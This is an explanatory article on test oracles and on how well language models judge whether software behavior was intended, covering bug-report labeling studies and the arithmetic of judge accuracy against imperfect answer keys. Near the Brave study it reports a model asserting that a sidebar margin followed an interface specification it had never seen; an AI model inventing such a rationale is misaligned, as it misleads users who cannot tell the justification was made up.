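# Can language models tell whether a system's behavior was intended?

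## What a test oracle is and what "intended" means

In software testing, a test oracle is the procedure, document or person used to decide whether a program behaved correctly. A tester runs the program, called the system under test, on a chosen input and uses the oracle to judge the result. In recent years developers have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, for this job. Some ask a model to write the checks that a test will run, and others show it a program's behavior and ask whether that behavior is a bug. In both cases, the correct answer depends on what the people behind the program intended it to do, which they often never wrote down.

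The computer scientist William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of work up to 2012. Three years later, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, in a passage that the software tester Michael Bolton quotes on his site DevelopSense. Howden's examples were tables, values worked out by hand, simulation results and informal descriptions of a design. All of these lie outside the program, because a program's output cannot serve as its own standard.

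People write some programs to find answers nobody has yet, so testers have no correct output to compare against. Elaine Weyuker, an early theorist of testing, called these programs non-testable. She and a colleague, Davis, proposed a workaround called a pseudo-oracle, in which a second team independently writes the same program. If the two versions disagree, at least one has a fault. Weyuker also noticed that a tester can often recognize a wrong result without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of a cosine of 4.2, which must be wrong because cosines never exceed 1.

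Ordinary software has a more mundane form of the same difficulty. Someone could in principle state what it should do, but no one has, or the statement is out of date. This is the oracle problem, the difficulty of obtaining a reliable test oracle. Barr and colleagues call it a significant bottleneck in their survey of 694 publications. After nearly four decades of research, tools could generate test inputs automatically, but in most industrial testing a person still had to check the outputs. The survey sorts the publications by how they address the problem. Of these, 317 use formal specifications, and 245 derive the oracle from other material, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 concern failures that are obvious in almost any program, such as crashes. The remaining 56 accept that no automatic oracle exists and try to reduce the work a person has to do.

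The survey also defines an oracle mathematically. An oracle *D* is a partial function from a record *a* of a test (what the tester did to the system and what the system did in response) to true or false, where true means acceptable. It is partial because it may have no answer for some records. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that covers every record and is always right. *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*), meaning that it accepts only correct behavior and so lets no bug through. *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), meaning that it accepts all correct behavior and so raises no false alarm. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete, and nobody has access to *G* outside trivial cases.

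### Intended and implemented behavior

Implemented behavior is what a system does, and anyone can discover it by running the system. Intended behavior is what the people responsible for the system meant it to do. A bug is a mismatch between the two. But it can be unclear whose intention counts. The current maintainer may want something different from what the original author wanted, a written requirement may record neither intention, and users form their own expectations.

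A dispute of this kind, over whether February 29, 1900 should exist in spreadsheets, has lasted for decades. The year 1900 was not a leap year, because under the Gregorian calendar a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Lotus 1-2-3, an early spreadsheet program, treated it as one anyway. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, this made leap years easier for the program to handle and did almost no harm to date calculations. Microsoft then built the same assumption into Excel so that both programs would number days the same way and users could move worksheets between them. In that numbering, which the text of the ECMA-376 file standard on docx4java sets out, day 59 is February 28, 1900, and day 61 is March 1, so day 60 is a February 29 that did not exist. As a result, Excel's WEEKDAY function returns the wrong day for dates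 before March 1, 1900. Microsoft has chosen not to fix this, though it could, because almost every date in existing worksheets would then shift by a day.

Whether this is a bug depends on whose intent counts. The Lotus programmers may have taken a deliberate shortcut or forgotten the century rule; Microsoft's account is consistent with either. Microsoft, which maintains Excel, calls the behavior incorrect and keeps it on purpose. It first did so to match Lotus, but by the time of its *SpreadsheetML Dates*, it cared more about protecting the billions of existing spreadsheets.

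Written requirements differ on whether programs must treat 1900 as a leap year. ECMA-376 requires programs that use the old numbering to treat it "as though it was a leap year". The ISO/IEC (2012) amendments to the international version of that standard removed "the leap year bug" from one part but specified in another that files in the backward-compatible Transitional format "must always exhibit" it. A program that writes such files without the bug therefore violates its specification. Durusau's 2010 draft for the rival OpenDocument format left the choice to each program.

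Users also disagree. Someone who looks up a weekday in January 1900 wants the correct day, while someone with twenty years of worksheets wants nothing in them to change. When a user of LibreOffice, a free office suite, reported that its spreadsheet program gave different dates from Excel, someone replied on the LibreOffice bug tracker that this was not a bug because the mistake was in Excel.

Testers have long dealt with such conflicts. In 2012 Bolton published a list on DevelopSense of eleven things a tester can compare a product with, including its past versions, similar products, important people's claims about it, what reasonable users might want, and outside laws and standards. He treats every item as fallible. He writes that when a product departs from a standard, the tester has an issue to raise until the people responsible for the product declare whether they will follow the standard,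 break parts of it, or reject it.

That lets the people in charge decide what counts as intended, which fits the definition above. By this test, Excel's handling of 1900 is intended even though it gets the calendar wrong, because Microsoft has considered the issue and stated its position. But for most behavior of most programs, no one makes such a statement, so a tester has to argue from whatever evidence is available.

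### Seven sources of authority

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) sorts oracles by that evidence, which it calls the source of authority, meaning what one would point to when defending a pass or a fail. The paper reviews 83 peer-reviewed studies of oracles that involve a language model. It illustrates its scheme with a small function, isLeapYear, which should return true for leap years and false for other years. If the programmer remembered only the rule about dividing by 4, the function would return true for 1900, which was not a leap year. How an oracle treats this answer depends on which of the scheme's seven sources it relies on.

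An implementation-derived oracle takes its expected answers from the existing code or its existing tests. If a leap-year function wrongly returns true for 1900, true becomes the expected answer and the function passes. Such an oracle will catch a later change in behavior, but it cannot detect a fault that is already there. Existing code or tests were the main source of expected answers in 17 of the 83 studies.

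An earlier version of the program does slightly better, if the fault is new. If last month's isLeapYear returned false for 1900, a comparison exposes the change; if it returned true, the fault passes again. The comparison also flags correct changes, because when someone repairs the function, the old and new versions disagree. Barr and colleagues point out that when requirements change, the oracle has to change too, so an earlier version can stand in for intention only where nobody meant to alter anything. Only two studies rely mainly on earlier versions, although regression oracles, which record current behavior and flag later changes to it, are common in automatic test generators.

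The implicit-intrinsic oracle checks only for crashes and malformed output. The function returned a proper true-or-false value without crashing, so it passes, and it would have passed with either value. This oracle cannot detect a wrong answer that is well formed. It needs no knowledge of the program, which is why crash oracles matter so much in security work. Even so, whether a crash is a fault can depend on what was intended. Barr and colleagues mention systems whose purpose is to find crashes, and for which a crash is a desired result. No study in the review used this oracle as its main source, partly because detecting a crash doesn't require a language model and Mughal and Bilal excluded designs that don't need one.

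The other four sources use information from outside the program, and each can catch the error. A specification-derived oracle relies on an inspectable description of intended behavior. Most often this is ordinary prose, such as a docstring, the short explanation that programmers attach to a function. If the docstring for isLeapYear contains the century rule, the expected answer for 1900 is false and the function fails. If the docstring reads "true for every fourth year", the function passes. This kind of oracle repeats every mistake in its text and can't judge behavior that the text doesn't cover. Specification-derived oracles are the largest group, with 35 studies, of which 23 used natural language, 7 used semi-formal descriptions such as structured rules, and 5 used formal logic.

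A reference-differential oracle compares the function with a separate implementation. A correct calendar library returns false for 1900, so comparing the function with it exposes the fault. If Excel were the reference, the oracle would pass the faulty function and flag a correct one, much as happened with the LibreOffice user. The oracle misses any error that both implementations share, so its value depends on how independently they were developed. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed reference as strongest, a comparison among existing programs as weaker, and agreement among several versions written by one language model as weakest. Five studies belong to this group.

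A person can also supply the criterion directly for a single judgment, as in seven of the studies. Someone who remembers the century rule will reject the answer for 1900, but someone who learned only "every four years" will unknowingly repeat the programmer's mistake. If the person writes the criterion into a lasting document, Mughal and Bilal count it as a specification, because they classify by what the verdict is based on, not by who supplied the criterion.

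The last source, the model-parametric oracle, has no counterpart in the older survey. It relies only on what a language model learned in training, with no outside reference. This should work well for leap years, because the rule appears in many public texts, but it cannot detect an intention specific to one project. A model that judged Excel's date code this way would report a bug, and Microsoft would close the report because the behavior is intentional. Mughal and Bilal warn that such a verdict can be wrong "with no signal that it is". Seventeen studies depend mainly on this kind of oracle, seven of them in mobile apps, graphical interfaces and automated driving, where testers seldom have an executable specification.

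Mughal and Bilal argue that the source behind a verdict limits how far anyone should trust it, and that a model's unaided knowledge is the least anchored source. They say this is a conceptual claim that they did not measure. By trust they mean the independent grounds for a verdict, not a low error rate, and they grant that a defective specification can rank below a well-tested reference implementation. The leap-year function is a similar exception, because a model's memory of the calendar is a better guide than a careless docstring.

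One of their boundary rules also needs care when the question is about intention. It separates a specification from a model's own knowledge by whether anyone can inspect it, regardless of who wrote it. If a model writes out the rule it believes isLeapYear should follow and then tests against that text, the result can count as specification-derived. Writing the rule down makes it easier to challenge, but doesn't bring it any closer to what the people responsible for the program intended unless one of them reads it and agrees.

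### A model judge is a mechanism

A model judge is a language model that gives the verdict itself instead of writing a check for something else to run. Researchers often call this technique "LLM as a judge", which sounds like a ground for belief. Mughal and Bilal separate three things that the label blurs: the oracle's source, its form, and its mechanism. The form might be an assertion, which is a line in a test stating a condition that the result must meet. The mechanism is how someone or something computes pass or fail, for example by running an assertion or asking a model.

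Suppose a tester asks a model whether true is the right answer for 1900. If the prompt includes the docstring, the tester can defend the verdict by pointing to the docstring. If it includes a colleague's rubric, the defense is the colleague's opinion, and if it includes the output of last year's release, the defense is that output. If the prompt contains only the question, the tester has only the model's training to rely on. The model might give the same answer in all four cases, but a skeptic would have to check something different in each. Twenty-two of the reviewed studies used a model judge somewhere in the process. The judge relied mainly on the model's own knowledge in nine of them, a specification in eight, criteria from a person in three, a prior version in one and the existing implementation in one.

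Asking a language model the same question many times does not make it a source of information about what was intended either. Barr and colleagues allow for oracles that give a probability instead of a fixed answer, and they show that asking such an oracle repeatedly helps only if it is clearly more likely than a coin flip to give the right verdict on the case at hand. A model that makes random mistakes can meet that condition. But if it has misinterpreted what a program is for, it will make the same mistake on most attempts, and a majority vote will make the wrong verdict look more reliable.

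In most of the studies (65 of 83), the model writes a check that another mechanism then applies, typically by running it against the program. In 16 the model itself is the judge, and in 2 it validates an oracle that came from elsewhere. Just over half of the studies, 42 of 83, reach a verdict without a specification. Mughal and Bilal estimate that their screening may have missed about four eligible studies, and if all four used specifications, the share would fall to just below half. Working without a specification makes these tools appealing because they can be used on undocumented code, but it also makes their verdicts harder to defend when someone disputes them.

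These figures describe what researchers had built by mid-2026, often with older models. Among the studies with one main model, 20 used OpenAI's GPT family, 16 of them a GPT-4-class model and 4 the earlier GPT-3.5. The counts also don't measure how well the oracles catch bugs. To assess an oracle, 52 studies compared it with a known one. Only 13 tested whether it could detect faults in mutants, which are copies of a program with a small fault inserted on purpose. An assertion can closely resemble a good one and still be too loose to fail on anything. Weak or missing assertions were a problem in 38 studies, while 11 reported assertions so strict that they reject correct behavior.

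### Measuring a judge's errors

Suppose a model judges 200 program behaviors, of which 20 are bugs and 180 are intended.

| | Judge reports a bug | Judge reports intended behavior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually a bug | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Actually intended | 15 | 165 | 180 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, here 15 of 30, or 50 percent. The false discovery rate is the share of reports that are false alarms. It equals one minus precision, so here it is also 50 percent. Recall is the share of real bugs that the judge found, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, a sound oracle would have perfect recall because it misses no bugs, and a complete one would have perfect precision, provided that it reports any bugs.

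F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a judge cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 doesn't show whether most of the judge's errors are false alarms or missed faults, which cause different problems for a team.

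Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 180 of 200, or 90 percent. It is a poor guide here because the base rate of unintended behavior, its share of the cases judged, is 20 in 200, or 10 percent. A judge that called every behavior intended would also score 90 percent but would find no unintended behavior.

A judge's precision also depends on the base rate of bugs. The judge in the table catches three bugs in four and raises a false alarm on one intended behavior in twelve. On 240 cases, half of them bugs, it reports 90 real bugs and 10 false ones, so its precision is 90 percent. On 2,000 cases with only 20 bugs, it reports the same 15 real bugs as in the table but also 165 false alarms, so its precision is about 8 percent. A benchmark with equal numbers of bugs and non-bugs can therefore make a judge look far more useful than it will be on working software, where most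 behavior is intended.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. With the truth as the second rater, the judge in the table agrees on 0.90 of cases. Chance would give 0.15 × 0.10 for "bug" plus 0.85 × 0.90 for "intended", or 0.78, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), about 0.55. For the judge that never reports a bug, kappa is exactly 0. Kappa is most useful when nobody knows the truth and two people have given their opinions, but it measures only agreement, so two testers who have both forgotten the century rule will agree about 1900 and both be wrong.

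In their own screening, Mughal and Bilal had Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, sort 2,245 search results by relevance, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. It kept 178. Two people then checked all of these and a random tenth of the discards, 207 records. They agreed on whether to keep a record 90.4 percent of the time, almost the same raw agreement as in the invented table, but their kappa was higher, at 0.79, because relevant records made up about three in ten of their set and chance would have produced less of that agreement. They upheld 114 of the model's 178 choices, a precision of 64 percent, and found one relevant record among the discards, so recall on the records they checked was 99.1 percent. Since they sampled only a tenth of the discards, that one miss stands for about ten overall, which would put recall across the whole collection nearer 92 percent, with a wide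 margin because the estimate is based on a single missed record.

All of these measures except kappa need an answer key, and for intended behavior the key is itself a set of verdicts from some source. Of the 83 studies, 37 used a key supplied by people, 20 took it from existing tests, 15 from a reference implementation and 8 from a specification. The choice of source can affect which answers are marked wrong. If the programmer who forgot the century rule also wrote the tests for isLeapYear, a key built from those tests will mark a judge wrong for reporting the bug.

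## How people and models sort bug reports from intended behavior

Most software projects keep a bug tracker, a database where users and developers report problems. Each report has a type, such as bug or feature request, and developers record an outcome, such as "fixed" or "invalid", when they close it. These labels reflect people's judgments about what a program should do, and researchers have long treated them as correct. They are less reliable than they look, because the person who files a report usually picks its type, often without knowing how the program is supposed to work, and developers seldom correct it later.

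### Rereading 7,401 reports

For *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), Herzig, Just and Zeller of Saarland University measured how often the types were wrong. They collected the 7,401 reports that developers of five open-source Java projects had closed as fixed. They read each report and its comments, and looked at the code change if the text left the problem unclear. They then assigned each report a category based on the work that had resolved it: bug, feature request, improvement, documentation, refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) or other.

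Under their rules, a report counts as a bug if it describes a null pointer exception, an error that occurs when a program tries to use an object that isn't there. It also counts as a bug if the discussion concludes that developers had to correct what the code does, or if the fix removes a run-time or memory problem, such as an endless loop, that a defect caused. Requests for new functions count as feature requests, and complaints about wasteful algorithms or the content of log messages count as improvements. When no rule applied and the code change did not show which type was right, the researchers kept the report's original type.

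By these rules, 33.8 percent of the reports filed as bugs were not bugs. The share ranged from 24.9 percent in the Jackrabbit project to 40.8 percent in Rhino. Only 3.9 percent of the reports filed as bugs were feature requests, while 9.0 percent were improvements, 5.1 percent concerned documentation, 2.8 percent were refactorings and 13.0 percent were various other tasks. Errors in the opposite direction were rare, with 2.8 percent of feature requests and 2.3 percent of improvement requests turning out to be bugs.

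A user complained that Tomcat, a web server, ignored a setting called compressableMimeTypes. The developers corrected the spelling in the documentation, so Herzig and colleagues classed the report as a documentation problem. The user had judged the server by its documentation, as a specification-derived oracle would, and the documentation was wrong.

Misclassified reports matter to researchers who try to predict which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. These researchers match bug reports to the code changes that resolved them and mark every changed file as defective, so a file with working code gets marked if the "bug" was a missing explanation in a comment. Averaged over the five projects, 39 percent of the files marked defective had no report that was still classified as a bug after the rereading. The figure was 21 percent for Tomcat and 70 percent for HTTPClient. Among the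 tenth of files with the most bug reports, between 16 and 40 percent dropped out of that group when only real bugs were counted.

### What the rereading rests on

Herzig and colleagues worked from the written record and did not ask the projects' developers what they had intended. Herzig read all 7,401 reports. His coauthor Just then classified the 3,093 whose type Herzig thought was wrong, without seeing the new type Herzig had chosen. They disagreed on 340 of these (11 percent), although the paper reports 94 percent agreement. They settled the disagreements together, refining some rules in the process. Nobody reread the other 4,308 reports, so Herzig and colleagues call their error rates a lower bound, but this is true only if one accepts their rules.

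One of those rules counts a report as an improvement if it asks developers to bring an existing feature into line with its specification or documentation. Many people would call that a textbook bug, because the implemented behavior doesn't match the intended behavior. Another rule puts code that violates one of the Java language's written conventions under "other" if nothing has failed yet. The paper doesn't give the number of reports that each rule affected, so readers can't tell how far 33.8 percent would fall under a definition based on intent. The authors acknowledge that different rules would change their results, and they printed theirs in full so that readers could judge them.

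The choice of reports is an even bigger limitation here. The sample contains only reports that developers closed as fixed, so it leaves out those they rejected because the program was behaving as intended. The 33.8 percent is therefore the share of these "bug" reports that described some other kind of task developers agreed to do, not the rate at which users mistake intended behavior for a bug.

Herzig and colleagues suspect that most reports are given the wrong type because users and developers see problems differently. Users tend to regard any problem as a bug, many trackers select "bug" by default, and a developer who has solved the problem has little reason to correct the report's type. The researchers add that developers also disagree with one another about what a bug is, but that this hardly matters for everyday purposes, since a problem that bothers users deserves attention whatever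 its type.

### A replication on 38 projects

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Issues with SZZ*, named after a standard algorithm for tracing a bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug. They took 11,295 reports that had been filed as bugs and linked to a code change, from 38 Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. This time two people labeled every report independently, and a panel of three settled disagreements without knowing who had chosen which label. If there was doubt, the report kept its bug label.

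In the median project, 42.3 percent of the reports filed as bugs were something else, and in the best project about a fifth were. The median is higher than the 2013 result, but just inside the range of 27.4 to 42.9 percent that the researchers had calculated from the earlier data. They also checked 1,833 reports of other types and found that 1.3 percent were bugs. Both parts of the original finding therefore held up, since people often filed other issues as bugs but rarely filed real bugs as something else.

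The replication by Herbold and colleagues addresses the worry about having a single first reader. It is a weaker test of the rules, because the team reused most of them. They merged feature requests, improvements and refactorings into one category and added another for problems in a project's tests. They showed that different people who apply similar rules to different projects get similar numbers.

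Herbold and colleagues revised their interpretation of these labels. They consider the labels wrong for researchers who study defects, but perhaps not for developers, who may use "bug" for anything undesirable, including missing documentation, a failing test or a program that stopped working when a new version of Java came out. The Java case is a real disagreement about intent. The code does what its author meant it to do when writing it, but the project's current maintainers want it to run on the new version. The user who called it a bug was right if the standard is what the maintainers intend now.

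Herbold and colleagues also tested whether wrong labels matter more in the data used to train a predictor or in the data used to score it. They built a program that predicts which files are defective and estimated, for each of 203 software releases, whether using it could ever save money. It could not for 42 percent of releases when it was trained and scored on cleaned labels. When it was trained on the usual uncleaned labels but scored on cleaned ones, the figure was 46 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they scored that same predictor on uncleaned labels too, the figure rose to 72 percent. The uncleaned labels also contained mistakes about which release a bug belonged to, so wrong report types account for only part of the increase.

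### Language models on Linux kernel reports

Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, receive many reports of problems that turn out not to be kernel bugs. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating False-Positive Bug Reports in the Linux Kernel*, collected 2,006 reports from January 2020 to July 2025. People filed 1,375 of them on the kernel's Bugzilla tracker, and the other 631 came from Syzkaller, a Google tool that feeds the kernel unusual sequences of commands and reports crashes. In total, 1,509 reports described real bugs and 497 did not.

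Unlike the 2013 sample, this one includes reports that developers rejected, so it bears more directly on intent. A report counted as a real bug if developers acknowledged the defect and fixed it. It counted as a non-bug if the cause was misuse, a faulty setup or a misunderstanding, and developers changed no code. The maintainers' response was thus the authority on whether a report described a bug. Non-bugs drew about as much discussion as real bugs. On Bugzilla, non-bugs averaged 5.9 comments and real bugs 5.5, and half of the non-bugs remained under discussion for more than four days.

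The researchers also sorted the non-bugs by cause. External software, hardware or firmware caused 229 of the 497. Another 195 (39.24 percent) came from misunderstood features or limitations, where somebody took intended behavior for a bug. Of these, 135 concerned behavior that the kernel's designers took for granted and outsiders could not easily see, such as delaying work until it is needed. Another 47 came from people or tools unaware of a deliberate restriction, and 13 from misreading something like an error code. Faulty configuration and incorrect usage caused the rest of the 497.

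These misunderstandings caused 114 of the 194 non-bugs reported by Syzkaller, an automated testing tool (59 percent), but only 81 of the 303 that people reported on Bugzilla (27 percent). Syzkaller can reach valid states that users rarely see, and it has no information about which of them the designers allowed for.

Tian and colleagues then asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, to sort the Bugzilla reports into real bugs and non-bugs. They tried five prompts. The simplest contained definitions of the two classes and the report's title and description. The others added guidelines about common causes, two worked examples, instructions to reason step by step, or the most similar real bug and the most similar non-bug, which a program retrieved from the labeled collection. Adding similar reports, a form of retrieval-augmented generation, worked best, with accuracy of 0.81,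 precision of 0.85, recall of 0.91 and F1 of 0.88.

The reported precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.91 are for recognizing real bugs, although the paper's summary presents them as a measure of how well language models spot non-bugs. The discussion of the results makes this clear, and arithmetic confirms it. A recall of 0.91 means that the model recognized about 976 of the 1,072 real bugs. With a precision of 0.85, it must have called about 1,148 reports real bugs, including about 172 non-bugs. It therefore correctly flagged about 131 of the 303 non-bugs, for a total accuracy of (976 + 131) / 1,375, or 0.80, which matches the published 0.81 apart from rounding. If non-bugs had been the positive class, the same precision and recall would have produced an accuracy of about 0.94.

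The model therefore missed about 57 percent of the non-bugs. The same calculation works for the other prompts. The last row adds a judge that always answers "real bug."

| Method | Accuracy | F1 for real bugs | Real bugs recognized | Non-bugs flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.70 | 0.81 | 83% | about 27% |
| Added guidelines | 0.71 | 0.81 | 80% | about 38% |
| Two worked examples | 0.73 | 0.83 | 83% | about 40% |
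| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.67 | 0.77 | 72% | about 51% |
| Similar past reports | 0.81 | 0.88 | 91% | about 43% |
| Always "real bug" | 0.78 | 0.88 | 100% | 0% |

Calling every report a bug without reading it gives an accuracy of 0.78 on this test and would give 0.75 on the full set of 2,006. This beats four of the five prompts on accuracy and ties the best one on F1. The best setup can still distinguish bugs from non-bugs to some extent, since its Cohen's kappa against the labels works out to roughly 0.38. But about 96 of the roughly 227 reports it called non-bugs were real bugs, so a maintainer who closed them all unread would discard roughly two real bugs for every three false alarms avoided.

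GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, performed almost identically with the same retrieved cases. Accuracy was 0.79 on the 104 reports newer than DeepSeek-V3's training data, where always answering "real bug" would have scored 0.76. When the researchers split the data by date, accuracy was about 0.76 on reports from after September 1, 2023. Both models are now old, and the study includes no figures for newer ones.

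These results make it hard to draw conclusions about intent in particular. Only 81 of the 1,375 test reports involved a misunderstood feature or limitation, because the test left out the Syzkaller reports. The researchers say the model performed broadly similarly across causes, except that it did worse on external dependencies and better on incorrect usage, but they give no score for misunderstandings.

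The labels also raise a concern. DeepSeek and Qwen, another Chinese model, proposed a label and a justification for each report before two of the researchers checked it. The researchers' agreement was very high, with a kappa above 0.95 by the end. Seeing the same suggestions may have helped them agree, and dropping reports without a clear resolution would have helped too. DeepSeek-V3 was then evaluated against labels that a DeepSeek model had helped to draft. GPT-4o scored similarly, which suggests that this gave DeepSeek no great advantage, but all of these models could still be making the same mistake.

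### Deciding why a report is not a bug

In *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports*, Gön, Dinç and colleagues (2026) asked newer models the narrower question of why a bug report was invalid. The models chose among seven reasons for reports that the developers of Brave, a web browser, had labeled as invalid. One reason was "Working as Designed", for software that does what it should while the user expects something else. In one such case, a user complained that Brave restarted after every update, and the maintainers replied that updates take effect only on a restart.

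To make an answer key, three of the researchers reread a random sample of 302 of Brave's "invalid" reports from 2022 onward. Two people labeled each report, and the third broke ties. Sixty of the 302 reports (19.87 percent) described real defects that required a code change. Herzig and colleagues had measured the opposite error, finding that a third of the reports labeled as bugs were not bugs. The researchers set aside the 60 real defects and 54 other reports, such as internal tasks and discussions too thin to judge. Of the remaining 188 reports, 48 were Working as Designed, the largest group.

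Six models took the test in three runs each, with a majority vote deciding the answer. Their F1 scores for Working as Designed, from the report's title and text alone, were:

| Model | F1 for "Working as Designed" |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.66 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.60 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.49 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax) | 0.49 |

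Gemini's score for recognizing intended behavior rose to 0.70 when it could also see similar past reports and pages from the project's wiki. The best score was 0.81 for recognizing feature requests and 0.85 for problems that nobody could reproduce. Feature requests are often recognizable from their wording, but a report about intended behavior reads like any other bug report because the person who wrote it believed there was a bug.

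With 48 cases, small gaps between models mean little, and the paper has blank placeholders where the rates of agreement between the three runs should be. The models also had an easier task than a maintainer does, because Gön and colleagues told them that every report was invalid. A score of 0.70 therefore shows some skill in telling intended behavior from other kinds of non-bug, but not in telling it from a defect.

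One Brave report concerned a rise of about 10 megabytes in memory use, which the maintainers had accepted in order to add a new protection against attacks. A model that saw only the report asked for steps to reproduce the problem, while one that could look up earlier discussions correctly answered that the increase was expected.

The other report was about uneven margins around a sidebar button. A model given only the report replied that the margin was deliberate and followed the interface specification. It had seen no such specification, and the developers had already corrected the margin in a newer version. The test is partly to blame, because the prompt ruled out "this is a bug" as an answer, but the model could have chosen "already fixed in a newer version". A user reading that reply would have had no way of knowing that the model had invented the design rationale.

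People found these judgments difficult too. The annotators' kappa on the type of report was 0.57, usually considered moderate agreement. Gön and colleagues conclude that this sets a practical limit on measurable performance, because some of the models' apparent errors are cases where informed people would disagree. When the kernel researchers began sorting non-bugs by cause, their kappa on the first 50 reports was 0.51, and it exceeded 0.95 only after they had discussed their differences and adjusted their categories. The higher figure shows that two people learned to apply the same rules, but a third person or a model that was not part of the discussion might still read the reports differently.

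### How wrong labels cap a judge's score

The effect of an imperfect key is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a judge is right about a fraction *a* of cases and the key is wrong about a fraction *e*, and that every case is either a bug or intended behavior. The judge and the key agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, since with only two possible answers, two wrong ones must be the same. If the judge's errors are independent of the key's, the first happens in *a*(1 − *e*) of cases and the second in (1 − *a*)*e*, so

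measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If a judge is right 95 percent of the time and the answer key is wrong 20 percent of the time, the judge scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77. Most of its apparent errors are errors in the key. A perfect judge would score 0.80, and no judge whose errors are independent of the key's could do better.

The formula can also be written as *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*). With *e* at 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.6*a*, so a ten-point improvement in a judge's true accuracy raises its measured score by only six points. Going from a true accuracy of 0.85 to 0.95 removes two-thirds of a judge's mistakes but raises the measured score only from 0.71 to 0.77. On a benchmark of two hundred reports, that difference could easily be due to chance.

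An error rate of a fifth is realistic for some labels, as the Brave sample shows, but the formula assumes that the key is equally likely to be wrong about bugs and non-bugs, which isn't true of trackers. *On the Feasibility of Automated Prediction of Bug and Non-Bug Issues* (Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch, 2020) lists the counts for the 38 Apache projects. Out of 30,922 reports, developers had labeled 11,154 as bugs, and the researchers confirmed 6,333 of those. If the reports of other types are all non-bugs, which is nearly true, developers mislabeled 4,821 reports, or 16 percent of the total.

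A judge that agreed with the researchers about every report would have an accuracy of 84 percent when scored against the developers' original labels. Its precision would be perfect, because the developers had also labeled everything it called a bug as a bug, but its recall would be 57 percent and its F1 only 0.72. A reader would conclude from these figures that the judge was too cautious and missed nearly half the bugs, even though it had found every bug the researchers identified.

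### Why the errors are not independent

If the independence assumption held, anyone who knew *e* could solve the formula for *a* and recover the judge's true accuracy from its score. In practice, the cases that confuse the people who make a key tend to confuse a judge as well. The general version of the formula has to include the fraction *b* of cases in which both are wrong:

measured accuracy = *a* − *e* + 2*b*

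For the judge with *a* of 0.95 and a key with *e* of 0.2, *b* could be anywhere from 0, if the judge and the key are never wrong on the same item, to 0.05, if the key is wrong every time the judge is. The measured accuracy then lies between 0.75 and 0.85. If their errors are independent, *b* is 0.01, which gives the figure of 0.77. The range is wider for a less accurate judge. One that is right 80 percent of the time and makes exactly the same mistakes as the key would get a perfect score, while the better judge could get at most 0.85.

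The 2020 paper by Herbold and colleagues describes one reason why models might make the same errors as people. People mislabel some reports at random, for example by leaving the type on its default setting, and mislabel others because those reports closely resemble bugs. A program trained on examples with random errors can still learn the right boundary between bugs and non-bugs, provided that correct labels outnumber wrong ones. If the wrong labels cluster near that boundary, the program learns to put it in the wrong place and repeats the mistakes.

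The researchers hoped that most errors were random. They trained classifiers, of a kind that predates today's language models, on data that included 607,636 unchecked reports. On checked reports, the classifiers did about as well as the developers' own labels had. This result is useful to anyone who lacks the time to check labels by hand, but it doesn't show whether most errors were random, because a classifier that had learned the developers' labeling habits would also do about as well as the developers.

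Human labelers and models can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same information. A user who doesn't know about a design decision can write a persuasive report of a bug that isn't one. If neither the person labeling the report nor the model judging it has information about the decision, both will accept the user's account. When annotators consult a model's suggestions, as in the kernel study, the answer key can also pick up that model's errors, which a similar model may repeat when it judges the reports. Language models also learn from public text, which may include the bug trackers themselves and their many reports that call a requested improvement a bug.

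Finally, when labeling errors lean in one direction, a judge that leans the same way scores better against those labels. Developers had labeled 11,154 Apache reports as bugs, and the researchers agreed on 57 percent of them. On these reports, a judge that called everything a bug would agree with the developers 100 percent of the time, while a judge that matched the researchers on every report would agree with the developers only 57 percent of the time. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the tracker would therefore favor the first, which doesn't need to read the reports.

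## Inferring intended rules from what programs usually do

Bug reports cover only behavior that someone noticed and complained about. For other behavior, a tester without written requirements can treat what the program usually does as a clue to what its developers meant. Researchers call this specification mining. It assumes that working software is mostly right, so a pattern that holds almost everywhere is probably deliberate and an exception is probably a mistake. Its weakness is that the evidence for a mined rule comes from the same code the rule will be used to judge.

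### Rules from recorded values

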